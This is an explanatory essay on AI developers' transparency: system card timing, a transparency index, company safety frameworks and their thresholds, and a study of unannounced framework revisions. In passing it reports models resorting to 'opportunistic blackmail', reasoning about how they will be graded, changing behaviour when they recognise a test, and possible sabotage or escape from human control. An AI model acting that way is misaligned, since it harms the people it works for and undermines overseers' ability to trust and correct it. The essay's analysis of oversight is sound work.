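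For a safety researcher, the same passage is about the limits of testing. Anthropic's tests no longer gave a clear negative result, which would be worth knowing even if Opus 4 later turned out to be harmless. To show that the company had read its results too cautiously, or not cautiously enough, she would need to know which results it would have accepted as clear.

A government official could read the passage as a warning that a company was selling something that might help people make weapons, or equally as reassurance that the company had chosen the stricter safeguards before it was sure it needed them. With enough access, the government could verify that the safeguards existed and worked. It could also run its own trial of the model. But the result would not contradict Anthropic if Opus 4 gave amateurs a great deal of help with weapons, or if it gave them none, because Anthropic had claimed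 neither.

Anthropic's claim about the threshold is therefore almost impossible to refute, but its claims about the safeguards are fairly easy to check. This seems reasonable as long as the doubt puts some burden on the company. Anthropic settled the question against its own commercial interest, so for most purposes it made no difference whether the model had really crossed the threshold. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is less comfortable, because a watchdog accused OpenAI of taking the same kind of precaution without all the safeguards that should have followed.

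The bargain also gives a company little reason ever to answer the original question. Fifteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still had not settled whether its models crossed what was by then called the CB-1 threshold. Its evidence for Mythos 5.1 was mixed:

- On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.
- On a test of designing DNA that slips past the screening systems of gene synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic's mark for even "low concern" was all ten.
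- Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it zero, the score for information no better than a textbook or a simple web search.

Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the threshold. It also warned that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place. That is a sensible use of its researchers' time, but it leaves open the question a government would probably most like answered.

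Anthropic did determine that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the next threshold, CB-2, which a model reaches if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. In one of the tests behind this determination, mixed teams of biologists and experts in using language models planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

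Someone could easily take this as a sign that the model replaces scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely overcome the gap in this scenario, but it gave more weight to the model's poor strategic judgement, its lack of new ideas and its tendency to make errors that only an expert would notice. Anthropic may well be right. Mowshowitz, reading the November card, agreed with the same decision about version 5.2 but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what kind of result would have triggered the threshold. Without such a statement, nobody outside the company knows what would show a claim like this to be false.

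### When a card is due

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, and free to everyone by the end of the month, without publishing a model card. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later neither had appeared, and Fortune pointed to the disclosure promises Google had made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Google's head of product for Gemini had meanwhile told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

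The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, thought it was meagre. Google told Fortune that it would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that Google might then never publish separate results for versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, even though adapting a model can change its behaviour markedly.

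Google's defence depended on the word "experimental", but its own card had at first called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a version updated on 9 May, Google DeepMind added a footnote that renamed it "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the name "Preview" to a newer model. The company had an innocent reason, since it now had two versions to tell apart. Still, a developer that owes a card only for models past the experimental stage, and decides which models to call experimental, can choose when the card is due.

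In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. It had given Fortune much the same answer in April. Google responded to both complaints about a missing document by saying that it had done the tests.

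OpenAI had its own dispute in the same weeks, over its release of GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. It said it would not publish one because the model was "not a frontier model". When CyberScoop, a security news site, asked for clarification, OpenAI pointed to its newly revised Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. It also pointed to a 2023 blog post in which it had said it would prioritise safety testing only for models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier".

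The results of these two tests could easily differ, because the first depends on what the new model might be able to do and the second on what competitors have released. Under the second, a model could count as frontier in January but not in June without changing. Both passages also concern which models deserve the most careful testing, not whether customers should receive a document. A critic quoted by CyberScoop expected businesses to use GPT-4.1 widely, and a business choosing a model wants to know how it fails whether or not a stronger one exists. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this, since it included GPT-4.1's scores on a new web page of safety results when it added the model to ChatGPT in May.

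Anthropic later took the opposite course with a comparable model. In July, it published a full *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, although it says in the opening summary that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already on sale. Anthropic uses the word "frontier" for a narrower purpose, allowing itself to leave out its most laborious tests when a model does not push the frontier. Customers still get a card that shows which tests are missing.

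Nobody has settled when a release happens, either. On 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns and gave it to a limited group. The model's safety report is dated October, and the company's blog post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), went up on 13 October. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but published the system card the same day.

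Google was late if a card is due when the first outsider gets access, but it may have been on time if the card is due at public release. The later date has some merit, because a limited release is a cautious way to begin and the company can include what it learns from early users. But those early users then have no card. California now requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, so timing is now a legal question as well as one of courtesy.

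### Counting what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, is the best-known attempt to measure whether the industry as a whole is becoming more open, which complaints about single cards cannot show. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. Its 100-point scale covers 15 areas, including how a company acquired its training data, who can use the model and what the company monitors after release.

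| Company | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 |

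The mean score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that among the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two. It blames "major changes in transparency practices", such as Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4 and Google's delay in publishing documentation for Gemini 2.5.

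The fall in the mean probably exaggerates the change. The researchers made several of the criteria stricter, and they scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. All four did badly, and without them the mean would have been about 49, roughly halving the drop. The index team's page *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the companies reported on themselves, while the team had to prepare reports for the other six. A company that fills in its own report can supply facts that an outsider would never find. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs filled in their own reports, but Meta did too.

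Anthropic scored 46 on the index, even though the Future of Life Institute's comparison found a high level of detail in its biological and chemical tests and none from DeepSeek. The two projects assessed different things. The index gives points for information about training data and economic impact, and a long card can cover severe risks in detail while leaving out almost everything a copyright holder or an economist would want to know.

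Neither project examines how well a company argues from its evidence. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study on a personal website, attempts this for eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, ranging from the GPT-4 system card to Meta's recent report on its Muse Spark model. It examines whether an outsider can follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, it argues, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how the company reached it. This is one close reading of a small selection, and another reader might find the gaps elsewhere, but a step of this kind is missing between the crop exercise and the CB-2 decision.

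### The case for a loose format

Developers have a good argument against the obvious remedy of giving them all the same form, as Grinnell did with his collectors. Anthropic writes in its September card that the risks change as models become more capable, so the way it assesses them "must evolve as new evidence emerges". A form written in 2023 would hardly have included a question about whether a model resorts to blackmail, yet two years later Anthropic had a section on "opportunistic blackmail" in the Opus 4 card. It could publish the finding at once because it didn't need a committee to add a heading first. In the Astra card, OpenAI likewise reports on "verbalized metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded.

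Old tests also become unreliable. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA screening test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. If a regulator had made the test compulsory, companies might still be reporting the results long after they had stopped trusting them.

But novelty makes a result harder to interpret. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to estimate how often it treated a situation as a test and let that shape what it did. The estimate was 43% of the transcripts in one audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, credits the company for looking into this but complains that it offers little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Readers therefore have reason to trust the audit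 less but can't tell by how much.

Changing an existing test also makes scores harder to compare. When Anthropic updated a virology test for newer models, two of its older models swapped places. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, and readers can judge that because it published both sets of scores.

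## Safety frameworks: thresholds, promises and discretion

When a developer reports in a system card that a model has crossed a threshold, it is applying a definition it wrote into its safety framework, usually before training the model.

### One threshold, step by step

A developer starts by naming the severe risks it will watch for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI identifies how it could cause serious harm and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI needs such safeguards even during development.

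OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model might find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them "without human intervention", or it might devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

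In early August 2026, after several days of tests on the unfinished Astra model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's activity as an agent, including during training. By 18 August it had also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, as it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold. It released Astra two days later with what it considered adequate safeguards.

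This is roughly how a framework is supposed to work, and OpenAI lost time and computing power by following it. But the threshold was not its only reason for slowing down. OpenAI also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, and said it now needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

The wording of the threshold also changed slightly. In September, OpenAI described it to the public as the ability to attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model could meet that standard with occasional help, so it is easier to meet than "without human intervention". OpenAI was probably trying to write plainly, and the looser wording favours caution here. But readers would draw different conclusions from the two versions about whether Astra had needed any help.

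### From one proposal to twelve frameworks

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In October, the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a guide to what companies might include in them. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in May 2024. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists the British guide first among the documents that informed it.

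Also in May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. (IBM and Samsung had published similar documents that METR did not include.)

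METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

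Every company had reserved a way to change its policy, but a third had not described when they would stop developing a model. METR also counted generously. For example, it included intentions to set up oversight under "accountability".

METR says all these policies aim to keep risk at an acceptable level. It said in a footnote to an earlier edition of the survey that nobody had agreed on what level was acceptable.

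### A procedure, a promise or a draft law

Companies mostly describe their frameworks as decision procedures. OpenAI says it created its framework as a guide to spotting new capabilities and planning how to respond. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns a staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to approve decisions about models, check major contracts and handle reports of noncompliance. Anthropic also values its policy as a "forcing function", because public goals push several teams to finish work that commercial deadlines might otherwise displace.

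A vague threshold isn't much of a problem for someone following a procedure. Staff can turn it into specific tests and ask the officer if they disagree about the wording. The best evidence for this reading is that OpenAI interrupted its own work in August, before anyone outside the company could have known that Astra was near a threshold.

Campaigners and independent critics read the same documents as promises, with good reason, because companies worded them that way. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI also assume that a company owes the public what it wrote. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, makes the same assumption. It concludes that the framework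 "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

Anthropic has sometimes held itself to the exact wording of its policy too. Its policy page still lists four shortcomings from the policy's first year, including a set of tests finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could identify that failure because the policy specified a three-month interval. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

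The third group of readers wants material for laws. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. METR's survey prints passages from the California law and the EU code below the company texts they resemble. A legislator reading a framework needs to know whether other companies could follow the same rules, and may care less whether the company that wrote them has followed them so far.

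Anthropic belongs to this group as well as the first. It uses part of its policy to guide its lobbying, and thinks that ideally third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

The current version of Anthropic's policy separates these purposes more clearly than most. A table lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold alongside what it recommends for the whole industry. For instance, if AI systems become able to sabotage the work of people who rely on them, Anthropic plans to describe the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its published risk reports. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, which is that developers should make "a strong argument" that their systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does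 not guarantee it.

This layout should prevent some misunderstandings. Campaigners can no longer reasonably read the recommendations as promises, since Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". But they include much of what campaigners would have wanted Anthropic to promise.

Companies have also begun to give regulators separate documents. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its policy and addresses California's legal definition elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match the law, but still bases its internal decisions on the Preparedness Framework. Because of this division, the Astra card contains ratings from one policy but no tiers from the other.

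### Where the discretion lies

The three leading developers leave themselves room for judgement at similar points in their safety frameworks. The table compares the threshold at which each requires its main safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and two decisions that follow from it.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) | 2 (April 2025) |
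| What the model can do | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats |
| Help compared with | Not specified | A world without generative AI | Tools available in 2021 |
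| Who accepts the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| Effect of rivals' weaker safeguards | Anthropic doesn't promise to meet its industry-wide standards alone | They can make the added risk of a release acceptable | OpenAI may relax its requirements, under conditions |

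The thresholds depend on words like "significantly", "severe" and "meaningful", and none of the companies quantifies them here. Google DeepMind has two threshold levels for weapons, which differ in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". Its glossary uses both adjectives to explain the levels but defines neither.

Anthropic is more exact about its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. In footnotes, it explains that the weapons would have to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and that the team might otherwise need hundreds of specialists. The model must "functionally substitute" for those specialists, but Anthropic has no footnote explaining that phrase. Its decision that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, despite the crop disease exercise, depended on what the phrase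 means.

The choice of comparison affects how much help a model appears to give. A chatbot that explains a laboratory technique gives a novice considerable help compared with the tools of 2021, but almost none compared with another chatbot from 2026. OpenAI fixes its comparison in the past, which prevents its threshold from rising as the public gets used to stronger models. Google DeepMind achieves the same thing by leaving generative AI out of its comparison. This is one of the few places where the companies have reduced their own freedom to interpret a threshold.

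Labs have more freedom over whether to run the tests. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first general release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes these could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It also sets "alert thresholds" that warn it before a model becomes dangerous. If a model triggers an alert but Google DeepMind judges that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but it means the company that has to respond to the alerts also decides what triggers them.

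The company does not identify who makes these decisions. The one-paragraph governance section in its framework describes the internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" but names no committee or officer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, describes that version as an improvement overall because of its new lower thresholds and stronger security, but calls the governance section "thin".

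Anthropic is much clearer. It names the people who approve its risk reports and gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so one of its own employees decides when two readings conflict.

There are some checks on that employee. At least 200 colleagues see each risk report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches to someone else. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic must also get an external review of any risk report that covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but can't overrule the company.

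### When competitors are less careful

All three companies also allow for the possibility that a rival will release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements in response, but it must first confirm that the situation has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

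Google DeepMind has no comparable list of conditions. When it judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are equally capable and poorly protected. It doesn't consider other companies' models when it judges safeguards against a model that might escape human control. The difference makes sense, because a criminal refused by one chatbot can try another, while a model that acts against its developer is dangerous whatever other companies have released.

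Anthropic's policy makes its commitment to delay models depend on its competitors. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay its most capable models in only two situations: when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over everyone else, or when all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

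Neither promise applies when a rival is close behind and careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful that rival is. A company would be most tempted to hurry under these conditions. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

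The argument about competition is reasonable for a single company but worrying when several use it at once. Each could point to the others' weak safeguards and relax its own without breaking its framework. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay ahead of the rival's would slow such a decline. Anthropic also has a clause that could strengthen safeguards. If a competitor introduces a much better one at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so.

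Under these clauses, developers have to read their competitors' safety documents and make a decision based on them. Anthropic can't know whether its promise to match other developers' safeguards applies unless those developers publish enough for it to judge. It notes that such commitments will help only if others invest in "legible demonstrations" that they take safety seriously. If the documents are too vague for a developer to judge its rivals' safeguards, it has less reason to strengthen its own.

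### Marking the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice from the other frameworks. Companies could therefore improve a good deal by borrowing from one another, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't explain all their omissions. But even the best available combination would meet only about half the standard.

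Almost all the companies failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or search systematically for unknown risks.

The finding about pauses describes a nearly universal gap, whereas METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. The results can differ this much on similar text because the two studies set different standards. METR would count a company's promise to stop if its safeguards are inadequate, even though an outsider couldn't tell from that promise which test result would make the company stop.

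Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The scores also predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks. Anthropic has since added numbers to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and Google DeepMind has added detail on how it manages risk, but neither has adopted a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

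### Why developers keep thresholds open

Developers reply that the science of testing is too immature for them to write precise rules. Google DeepMind gives this reason when it warns that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and it labels its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory. Microsoft, in a passage that METR reproduces, defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible across different models and contexts.

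Anthropic has the most persuasive evidence because it tried the alternative. Its first policy required tests that would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level, with a safety buffer large enough for a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, Anthropic admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish this buffer, and that no available technique could predict it with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The sixfold figure had made the policy look rigorous, but Anthropic had no reliable way to comply with it.

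Fixed tests caused similar trouble. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that they could miss new dangers or signal danger too early. It now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low, without specifying what evidence the argument should use. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

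OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September 2026, it proposed requiring developers to document their case for safety before continuing any major training run of the kind it had paused in August. OpenAI is still working on a framework for full safety cases, the structured arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use, and calls them an "aspirational north star".

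The developers' reply works well for tests and fairly well for thresholds, but it is much weaker for the critics' other demands. A company doesn't need better science to name the committee that accepts a risk, let an outsider challenge its interpretation, or announce when it has relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor. OpenAI has already promised to make such announcements. A company can also say how much danger it would accept even if it is uncertain how dangerous a model is, although that uncertainty makes it harder for anyone to check whether the company has stayed within the limit.

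## How safety frameworks change between versions

All twelve developers in METR's survey provide for revising their safety frameworks, and seven have published more than one version. A revised framework usually keeps its name, and readers still treat it as the same document. But a campaigner may be quoting a promise from 2023 while a customer relies on a recent summary and an official reads the current text. Grinnell could compare specimens from different decades because his collectors kept recording the same things about them. Readers of a framework can compare two versions only by going through both line by line, unless the developer tells them what it changed.

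Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how much developers disclose about changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve frameworks, 43 files in all, and the changelogs and blog posts in which the companies explained their revisions. Zhu then traced each commitment from the old version to the new in twelve revisions by seven companies, which produced 710 entries. The study counts as a commitment any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may".

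Between versions, a company may retain, strengthen, weaken or remove a commitment, move it to another document or a list of recommendations, or add a new one. If a company strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu counts it as weakened.

A change is *material* if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strongly the company is bound, what the company discloses, or what it must do about a result. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list began with "including" but not if it began with "for example".

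For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who had read only the company's account of the revision would know. If they would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the company had announced the change. If the company named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance, it had partly announced the change. Otherwise the change was silent. With M material changes, of which S are silent and P partly announced, there are two rates:

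- strict silent revision rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient silent revision rate = S / M

The gap between them, P / M, is the share of changes where readers would know roughly where to look but not what they would find.

### One small revision

In April 2026, Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to version 3.1 and published a *redline*, a copy with every edit marked. Zhu found 61 commitments, of which Anthropic had retained 56, weakened four and added one. The redline marks all five material changes, so both rates are zero.

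Anthropic also described the revision in prose, in a changelog and on its website. If those were the only accounts, one of the five changes would be silent and another partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, would be 40%, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent change, would be 20%.

Anthropic only partly announced a change to who checks a risk report before the company approves it. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said that "separate internal reviewers" would provide comprehensive feedback. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), it promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", so the reviewers no longer have to be separate. In the changelog, Anthropic mentions revising "how we use internal feedback on Risk Reports" but doesn't say that it removed this requirement.

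The unannounced change affects which unreleased models a risk report must cover. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to include an internal model if it could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Under version 3.1, it must include one that could pose significant risks beyond those of models covered in an earlier risk report. Once Anthropic has reported on one risky internal model, this rule therefore doesn't require it to include another that is no riskier, even though neither is public. The new wording could also require Anthropic to cover more models if it has released a riskier public model since its last report. Neither of the prose accounts mentions the change, although Anthropic promises in the same version to "record the differences from the prior draft in the Change Log".

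The two accounts also differ on how much changed. On its website, Anthropic describes "two minor updates" and says that neither significantly changed the substance. In the changelog, it lists three updates and concedes that one "involves some substantive changes". That update changes the threshold for automated AI research. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. It can now also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the rate of progress now counts only if automation could plausibly be responsible for much of it.

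### Eight revisions compared

The companies published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 252/392, or 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 118/392, or 30% (26% to 35%). The last column of the table gives the share of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated those commitments.

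| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
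| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four revisions were xAI's. The company published no account of any of them, so they have no silent revision rate, and the average excludes the company that explained its changes least. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71% and the lenient rate about 43%. The average also leaves out Anthropic's best practice, which is publishing redlines. According to its website, Anthropic has done this for five of its eight revisions, but not for the rewrite that produced version 3.0.

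Revisions with longer explanations didn't have much lower rates of silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as silent under the strict standard. Google DeepMind used 358 words to explain version 3.1 of its framework and had the lowest rate of silent changes. Zhu found that the strict rate tended to fall as the number of separate items in the account rose (a rank correlation of −0.58) and was less closely related to the account's length (−0.24). Neither correlation is precise, because there were only eight revisions.

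Some individual changes are more informative than the rates. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve. In its changelog, it called this "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". OpenAI's first framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The second has only a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

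An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety framework set a threshold for models that could accelerate AI development relative to 2020–2024 rates, giving "2x" as an example. Version 3.0 removed the number and compared progress with "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Perhaps more importantly, the threshold had covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate development this much, and version 3.0 shortened this to "has been used". Read literally, a model would not reach the new threshold until the acceleration had already happened.

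Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The companies also added 173 commitments, so the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily weaken to that degree. If every addition counted as a strengthening, those 230 changes would make up just under half of all material changes. Weakening a commitment can also make it more truthful. GovAI, assessing Anthropic's version 3.0, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though it worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken theirs.

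### How far to trust the figures

Zhu had a version of Claude do the first round of coding, using the texts, the companies' accounts and a codebook. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 led to one correction.

In three new runs, the model then coded 249 entries differently from Zhu at least once. Zhu reread them all, had new instances of the model code them again without seeing the earlier answers, and settled the remaining disagreements. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, largely because Zhu decided that the companies had partly announced many of the changes previously coded as silent. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a hint must be to count as a partial announcement.

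Zhu wrote the codebook, knew the hypothesis and made the final decisions, and no other person coded any entries independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. However, their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the main finding doesn't depend on a single coder. Awkwardly, all the machine coders came from Anthropic, whose policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the texts and codes so that others can repeat the work.

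The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company weakens a paragraph about security audits without announcing it, this counts as one silent change if Zhu treats the paragraph as one commitment, but as three if Zhu divides it into three, which raises the rate. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. That method favors the companies, because a whole section counts as announced if the company announced any change in it. If a section counts as silent when more than half its changes are, the strict rate is 58%.

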